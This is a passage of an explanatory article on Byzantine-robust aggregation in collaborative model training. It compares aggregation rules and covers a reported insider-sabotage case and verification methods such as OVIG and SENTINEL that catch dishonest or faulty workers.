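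Switching off the protection works well when the only threat is hardware faults, since an operator can test the machines first and a chip's defects don't depend on whether the protection is on. But an attacker could behave honestly until the switch and then send one enormous update. The operator could save the model before the switch and restore it after the attack, but that model would be the less accurate version.

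Operators who find faults by repeating calculations have less need for such a compromise, because their checks take computing time but leave correct updates unchanged, however unusual.

### How much the choice of rule matters

Shejwalkar and colleagues, whose attack experiments favoured norm bounding, also compared rules without an attack. Their 2021 figures are for CIFAR10 with 1,000 workers holding different kinds of data. In the last column, d is the number of model parameters and n is the number of updates per round.

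| Rule | No-attack accuracy | How the server's work grows |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 86.6% | d |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | d |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | dn log n |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | dn² |
| Geometric median | 84.6% | dn² |
| Median | 84.2% | dn log n |
| Bulyan | 81.1% | dn² |
| Krum | 46.9% | dn² |
| Majority vote on signs | 35.1% | d |

Bulyan selects updates with a rule such as Krum and then trims them. In a majority vote on signs, each worker sends only whether a parameter should go up or down.

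Krum loses almost 40 points because it uses only one worker's update at each step, and the workers here hold different data. Multi-Krum averages many updates and loses less than half a point.

The median and geometric median do much better than you would expect from their worst-case values. Both have a κ close to 1, yet they lose only 2 to 2.4 points. The updates in this test were probably much less lopsided than seven 0s and three 10s.

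The trimmed mean's perfect score is less informative than it looks. If Shejwalkar and colleagues again set f to the actual number of compromised workers, f was zero here and the trimmed mean was the same as the average. Multi-Krum would likewise have averaged nearly all the updates. A real server would have to drop some of what the workers send, and Chen, Zhang and Huang's results show how harmful that can be.

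The amount of computation doesn't depend on this problem. Averaging has to read every update, so its work grows with dn, a factor the table leaves out for the rules that need the least computation. Sorting the values multiplies that work by roughly log n, which is about 5 for 25 workers and 12 for 5,000. Multi-Krum's pairwise comparisons multiply it by n. Norm bounding avoids both increases.

### Mixing updates before applying the rule

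In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a way to keep more of the minority's data. The server divides the workers into small random groups, averages the updates within each group, and applies a robust rule to the group averages. They prove that Krum, the median and the geometric median aren't robust enough on their own when workers' data differ, but are with this extra step.

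Suppose the server pairs up the ten workers at random and takes the median of the five pair averages. Two times out of three, the three 10s fall into different pairs. The averages are then 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0, and the median is 5. Otherwise, two of the 10s share a pair, the averages are 10, 5, 0, 0 and 0, and the median is 0. If the server draws new pairs in every round, the result averages 3.33, close to the correct 3, whereas the ordinary median would be 0 every time.

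In any round, the result is still wrong by 2 or 3. But the errors go in both directions and mostly cancel over many rounds, whereas the ordinary median always leaves out the same hospitals.

Pairing reduces the number of Byzantine workers the server can tolerate, because one can spoil its whole pair's average. Three could control three of the five averages, so the median withstands two Byzantine workers instead of four. A trimmed mean that drops two of the individual values from each end also withstands two and returns 1.67 every time, which is closer to 3 than either 0 or 5 is, but too low. Larger groups would recover more of the average but tolerate even fewer attackers.

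The nearest neighbour mixing of Allouah and colleagues has a similar effect on the median. If the server prepares for one faulty worker, each update is replaced by the average of the nine updates nearest to it, and the median rises from 0 to 2.22. The median is 1.25 if the server prepares for two faulty workers and 0 if it prepares for three, since any rule with that guarantee must give 0 in that case. Mixing doesn't change any of the trimmed mean's results in this example.

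### Limits that adapt to the updates

Another approach is to shorten unusually long updates instead of discarding them. Norm bounding does this with a fixed limit, but honest updates usually get shorter during training, so a limit that suits the first rounds may be too high later. Adaptive clipping sets a new limit each round based on the lengths of that round's updates. For example, the server can shorten the k longest updates to the length of the next longest. If k is at least the number of attackers, they can't raise the limit above the length of the longest honest update.

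Shortening an update keeps its direction, which can preserve part of a minority's influence. Suppose seven workers send (1, 0) and three send (0, 3), so the average is (0.7, 0.9). A trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest values of each entry returns (1, 0), which removes the three workers' influence on the second entry. Shortening the three longest updates to length 1 before averaging gives (0.7, 0.3), which keeps a third of that influence.

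In the original example, the same method recovers nothing. The three longest updates have length 10 and the next longest has length 0, so the server shrinks every update to 0. Something similar can happen late in training, when the model already fits most workers well. Their updates become short, so the limit falls too, and the workers whose data the model still fits badly lose influence.

Adaptive clipping followed by averaging also lacks the usual worst-case guarantee. If nine honest workers send 1 and an attacker sends −1, all ten updates have the same length, so clipping leaves them unchanged and the average is 0.8, even though the honest workers agree exactly. Clipping first and then applying a robust rule restores the guarantee, but also the lower limit that comes with it.

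### Who bears the remaining cost

A robust rule can affect honest workers unevenly, and the average loss does not show this. In the example with losses, the fully protected model ends at θ = 0 and the averaged model at θ = 3.

| Workers | Loss with averaging | Loss with protection against three faulty workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven in the majority | 4.5 | 0 |
| Three in the minority | 24.5 | 50 |
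| Average of all ten | 10.5 | 15 |

The majority gains from the protection because it gets a model trained entirely on its own data. The three hospitals lose more than the majority gains, although they followed the procedure correctly. If the server measured accuracy only on patients like the majority's, the robust rule would look like an improvement.

Personalisation can recover some of the loss. Each worker trains the finished shared model a little further on its own data and keeps the result for itself. Shejwalkar and colleagues list two such methods with a no-attack accuracy of 86.6%, the same as averaging, but warn that they can't repair a badly corrupted shared model. A hospital with plenty of data could move its copy most of the way from 0 to 10. A hospital with few patients had the most to gain from training with others, but it would have little data to correct the model with.

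## Who could attack, and in which deployments

A robust rule burdens honest workers in every round, so an operator needs some idea of how likely an attack is. The likelihood depends mostly on who can become a worker and what they would gain by misbehaving.

| Deployment | Who can take part | What an attacker might want | Share one party could control | Checks on identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's data centre | Staff, contractors and intruders | Revenge, or an advantage for a rival | Every machine, through shared code | Employment contracts and access controls |
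| Phones | Anyone who installs the app | To damage a rival's product or plant a backdoor | Tiny with hijacked phones, possibly large with fake ones | Account and device checks, if the operator uses them |
| Hospitals or banks | Invited organisations | An advantage over a competitor, or a model without doing the work | From 1% in a group of 100 to 50% in a group of two | Known identities and contracts |
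| Open internet training | Anyone with suitable hardware | Payment for work they haven't done | Depends on how much hardware they can afford | Usually none, so the operator checks the work |

### An insider at ByteDance

Employees already have access to a data centre that an outsider would have to break into. The most widely reported accusation of an insider attack comes from ByteDance, whose engineers also supplied much of the evidence on hardware faults.

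In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the intern disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). The company called these claims exaggerated. It said the intern belonged to an advertising technology team and that the episode hadn't affected its commercial projects or its large language models. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put the damage at $10 million, but ByteDance's statement doesn't support a figure of that size.

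ByteDance sued the former intern in November for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) dates the alleged tampering to June and July. Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, describes an internal notice that accused him of changing code because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. Chen also cites a Chinese newspaper's unnamed source, who said the former intern had repeatedly denied any wrongdoing. The reports differ on the target. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes it as infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with the company's October statement.

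The dismissal and the lawsuit are therefore well established, while the sabotage itself remains ByteDance's allegation. All these reports date from before any judgment.

If the allegation is true, robust aggregation might not have helped. Comparing machines can't reveal a malicious change to code that they all run, just as it can't reveal a shared software bug. An operator would do better to keep earlier versions of the code and the model, and to require a second person to approve changes.

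The argument that attackers could earn more from other crimes doesn't apply to an employee with a grudge, who isn't motivated by money and already has access.

### Fake phones

The argument that attacks on phones are too expensive assumes that an attacker has to buy or hijack real ones. An attacker might instead run software that imitates phones and register each copy as a new worker. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* uses one fake worker for every five genuine ones, which makes a sixth of all workers fake.

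How realistic that is depends on how many users the app has. The attacker would need 200 million fake accounts in an app with a billion users, which the operator would almost certainly notice, but 10,000 would be enough in an app with 50,000 users.

Fake workers can also take part more often than real ones. Suppose a million real phones are each available for one hour a day, while 1,000 fake ones are available all the time. The fakes are 0.1% of the accounts. But at any moment about 42,000 real phones are available, so the fakes are about 2.3% of the workers the server can choose from.

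Norm bounding still limits what each fake worker can do, but their combined effect grows with their share of the workers. By the earlier calculation, attackers who control a sixth of the workers could push the model by about 83M over 500 rounds, compared with 0.05M for attackers who control 0.01%.

An operator can make fake workers more expensive by requiring each phone to prove, with a key built into its hardware, that it is a real device running the genuine app. An attacker then needs real phones, so the argument about cost applies. That argument is much weaker for an app that lets anyone create accounts without checking the device.

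### What a contract can deter

Hospitals and banks know who their partners are and can sue them, so few would probably attack one another as a matter of policy. But the threat of a lawsuit deters an organisation only if its partners could detect the attack and show who was responsible. If the penalty is $10 million and the chance of being caught is 1%, the expected penalty is $100,000.

Proving who is responsible may be difficult. With secure aggregation, the server can't tell who corrupted the total, even when the corruption is obvious. Without secure aggregation, the server can see that a hospital's update is unusual, but an honest hospital with unusual patients could send the same update. The other participants can't check the update by repeating the hospital's calculation, because they don't have its patients' records.

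A contract with a hospital also doesn't bind everyone who has access to the hospital's computers. A disgruntled employee or a hacker could send false updates without the hospital's knowledge. ByteDance presumably had a contract with its intern too, but it sued only after the alleged damage.

In a group of ten hospitals, a single compromised member is 10% of the workers, a thousand times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning on phones. Contracts make collusion among several members less likely, which is a reason to choose a small f, but not to set it to zero.

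### Open training over the internet

Some groups now train language models on computers that belong to strangers, which lets them use hardware they couldn't afford themselves. Several have limited the risk of attack by approving participants first. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. INTELLECT-1 trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 14 groups of machines, and Psyche Consilience is training one with 40 billion.

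Two other runs let anyone join. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier one in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. It trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters and was, to their knowledge, the first of its kind. Covenant-72B followed in 2026 with 72 billion parameters. Its participants needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, so the hardware cost kept out casual attackers. Both runs used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in digital tokens.

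Paying people to take part also gives them a reason to cheat. Participants in these runs can see one another's updates, so one could copy another's update and submit it before the deadline. A participant could also register under several names and send the same update under each.

Both runs used a system called Gauntlet to decide whom to pay and whose updates to use. A validator applies a worker's update to a copy of the model and measures how much the loss falls. If it falls from 3.00 to 2.98, for example, the worker's score for that round is 0.02. Because scores vary a lot from round to round, the validator converts them into a long-term ranking, like a chess rating.

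To detect copying, the validator gives each worker its own examples to train on. If the worker trains on them, its update should reduce the loss more on those examples than on random ones. Over many rounds, a copied update does better on the assigned examples about as often as it does worse. The 2025 system keeps a running average of these results and multiplies the worker's rating by it, which leaves a copier with a score near zero.

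The 2025 run also paid workers in proportion to the square of their score, after subtracting the lowest score. Suppose the lowest score is zero and someone with ten GPUs could score 10 as a single worker, or 1 with each of ten workers. The single worker would earn 100 units and the ten workers only 10 in total, so splitting up earns less. But if all ten workers submitted copies of the update that scores 10 and nobody noticed, they would earn 1,000 units, which is why the test for copying matters.

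Lidin and colleagues concede that a worker could still do harm with a single enormous update before its score fell. So the 2025 run scaled every update to the same length before averaging the 15 best workers' updates, which meant that none could contribute more than a fifteenth of the total length. Covenant-72B scales updates relative to their median length. Both methods are similar to norm bounding. Lidin and colleagues considered more sophisticated Byzantine-robust methods, but objected that many of them add a lot of computation or slow training down. The operators of these runs accepted strangers, yet chose scoring and length limits over the rules with worst-case proofs.

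The operators' reports provide limited evidence of actual misbehaviour. Lidin and colleagues write that equalising the lengths "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers", which implies that some workers sent bad updates. They give no count with this remark and don't separate sabotage from mistakes, though they note that participants may send faulty updates by accident while trying to raise their pay.

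Covenant-72B's finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Any cheating evidently didn't ruin the model, although MMLU wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

### Cheating to save work

People who copy updates to get paid are a third case, distinct from hardware faults and saboteurs. They act deliberately and adapt to the checks, as saboteurs do, but they don't want to harm the model, and each update they copy may be correct.

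Copying still makes training less precise. Suppose the server averages 15 updates, and five of them are copies of a sixth. The copied update has six times the weight of each of the other nine. The result is only as precise as an average of five independent updates, whereas discarding the copies would leave ten.

Krum can make this worse because it selects an update that is close to many others. In the earlier example, the honest workers sent 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. If the other two workers copy 1.4 instead of attacking, 1.4 gets the best score because its two nearest neighbours are identical to it. Krum then returns 1.4, which is further from the honest average of 1.0 than the 1.2 it returned under attack.

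Payment rules can also cause harm without anyone sending a wrong update. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes an earlier competition on Bittensor in which the winner took the whole reward. This encouraged participants to hoard their models. The replacement pays participants in proportion to their work.

An operator can deter people who cheat for profit by making honest work more profitable than cheating. Such incentives have no effect on a broken chip and little effect on someone who wants the model to fail.

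### Checking work by repeating it

The most direct way to check a worker is to have another worker repeat its work. Repeating everything exposes any difference as long as the two workers don't collude, but it halves how much training the same machines can do. Operators can reduce this overhead by repeating only a random sample of the work.

Checking results is harder when the hardware differs. ByteDance can make its machines produce bit-identical results, but strangers' computers may use different chips that add numbers in different orders and so get slightly different totals. A checker therefore has to decide how large a difference to attribute to hardware rather than to an attack.

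*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a customer who pays an outside company to fine-tune a model. Before the job starts, the customer or a third party trains the model briefly on several kinds of GPU and records how much the gradients differ. The limit is three times the largest differences recorded. The company then trains the model, saving a copy at regular intervals. When it finishes, it publishes a short code that fixes the contents of all the saved copies, so it can't alter them later.

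The system waits until this point to randomly choose which intervals to check. For each chosen interval, a committee repeats the training from the model saved at the start. It then computes one gradient on the resulting model and another on the model the company saved at the end of the interval. If the two gradients differ by more than the limit, the company loses its payment and a deposit.

In tests on four models, OVIG caught every case in which the company skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly used less precise arithmetic or altered the data. Typical differences were between about 700 and 2 million times the limit. Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the limit and stayed just below it while trying to change the model's answers to 100 chosen examples. On a language model, this attacker succeeded 86 times without the limit and never with it. The false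 alarm rate was at most 0.43% in the main tests and 1.1% when Su and colleagues reused a limit measured on different data.

These detection rates apply only to intervals that the committee checks. In the recommended setting, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, and five committee members each check 25 of them. These checks increase computation by 14.3%. A company that cheats in 50 of the 500 intervals has about a 93% chance of being caught, but one that cheats in a single interval has only a 5% chance.

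The deposit is meant to make up for the low chance of detection. Cheating doesn't pay if

(p − e)(R + D) > C + (1 − p)V

p is the chance of catching the cheat, and e is the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work. R is the payment, D is the deposit, C is what the company saves by cheating, and V is any other benefit it gets if nobody notices. Su and colleagues set e at 0.5%. Checking 1% of the intervals instead of 5% would reduce the extra computation to 3.1%, but it would raise the required deposit from $493 to $2,436.

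Such deposits can deter a company that wants to save a little computing time, but a saboteur may have much more to gain. If planting a backdoor is worth $1 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the payment and deposit together would have to exceed $21 million to deter the attack.

A backdoor might also need only one interval. In another of the paper's tests, changing 100 of 10,000 training steps altered the model's answer to a chosen example, while its accuracy on ordinary examples changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. If that run were divided into five intervals of 2,000 steps and the committee checked one, it would miss a change confined to a single interval four times out of five.

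OVIG checks one company rather than many workers. An operator could check each worker the same way in open training, where everyone can see the data. But hospitals and phone users would have to reveal their data to whoever repeated the work.

### Statistical checks on untrusted workers

Gauntlet needs each worker to send an update for the whole model, but when a model is too large for one participant's computer, each worker holds only a few layers. Each worker passes its intermediate results, called activations, to a worker with the next layers, and gradients come back. If a worker sends a false activation, the next worker uses it immediately, so a robust rule applied to the final updates comes too late.

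*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) puts trusted computers called verifiers between groups of layers. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it. It compares every new message with this average in four ways, including the size of the difference and the share of entries whose sign has changed. If a message is too unusual, the verifier replaces it with a stored average so that training can continue. It bans a worker after five such violations, or immediately if a message is extremely far from normal. It removes one violation when a worker behaves normally for 100 steps, so a brief fault needn't lead to a ban.

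The main tests used 128 workers and a language model with 600 million parameters. A quarter of the workers in each group were malicious. The table shows some of the results, with the final loss in the last two columns.

| Attack | Malicious workers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
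| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| Gradients disguised as normal variation | 79% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Gradients with their signs reversed | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped at random | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have wrecked the model, but missed some that did moderate harm. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks small enough to escape detection have a limited effect, and they prove a bound on it that grows with the detection threshold. But a loss of 3.990 instead of 3.819 means about 19% higher perplexity, which would probably matter to a developer.

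SENTINEL detected between 87% and 92% of the attackers on three datasets when 37.5% of the workers carried out a mixture of attacks. On one of those datasets, about one in six of the workers it flagged was honest. With a larger model of 4 billion parameters, it detected 69% of the attackers. It detected every attacker in a test where the attackers knew the method and imitated the running average, but false alarms increased when more than 60% of the attackers acted together.

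The verifiers need little computing power. At the paper's prices, a worker costs $1.212 an hour and a verifier $0.154. One experiment used 32 verifiers for 128 workers, so the verifiers would add about 3% to the cost. In the paper's comparison, doing all the work twice would catch every attacker but halve the training speed.

The operator also has to provide some trusted workers. SENTINEL assumes that honest workers hold the first and last layers, and that all workers are honest for the first 1,000 steps while the verifiers learn what is normal. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the operator run these steps on its own machines before admitting the public.

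They defend the high shares of attackers in their tests as standard in research on Byzantine failures, and say the aim is to deter attacks rather than to predict how many will occur. Shejwalkar and colleagues' objection to such shares is weaker here than it is for phones, because an open run may have only about a hundred workers, and one participant with enough hardware could supply a quarter of them.

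### Cryptographic proof

A worker could instead send a zero-knowledge proof that it performed the agreed calculation correctly. Anyone can check this mathematical proof quickly, without repeating the calculation or seeing the data. This would suit hospitals and phones, where repeating the calculation would expose private records.

Producing such proofs is slow. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving an update for a model as large as Covenant-72B could take up to two hours.

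Liu and Sharma combine cryptography that needs less computation with occasional repetition of training steps. After each step, the trainer records a short fingerprint of the model in a chain of signed records, which makes the history hard to alter later. A checker repeats randomly chosen steps. A dishonest change to only a few parameters will almost certainly alter the fingerprint. To avoid altering it, the trainer has to change many parameters, which is easier to detect by repeating the step. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the method took up to 19% more time and 11% more memory. The practical version relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with disguised software, and it certifies a single trainer's run rather than a group's.

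Even a perfect proof of correct training doesn't show that the data are true. A hospital with false labels could prove that it had trained on them correctly. Proofs therefore only limit a Byzantine worker to poisoning its data. In open training, the operator can also assign public data and require proof that the worker used it.

### Few reports of real attacks

There is very little public evidence of attacks on collaborative training. It consists mainly of the disputed ByteDance case, which concerns one company's own project, and brief remarks from the operators of open runs. The tests of SENTINEL and OVIG used simulated attackers, as did the earlier studies of phones.

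A lack of reported attacks doesn't show that attacks are rare, because backdoors and false labels may leave no obvious trace. When a model does get worse, engineers may blame a bug or a broken chip. Companies also have little reason to publicise an attack. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but made its statement in October, after rumours had spread online.

If 20 attacks had taken place and each had a 5% chance of being discovered and made public, there would still be a 36% chance of no reports. The lack of reports is evidence against very frequent attacks that are easy to notice, but only weak evidence against rare or subtle ones.

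Hardware faults are easier to count than deliberate attacks because an operator can repeat a calculation and see whether the answer changes, as ByteDance did. No operator has published a comparable search for attacks on phones or among hospitals, so nobody knows whether the 0.01% limit for phones is too high or too low.
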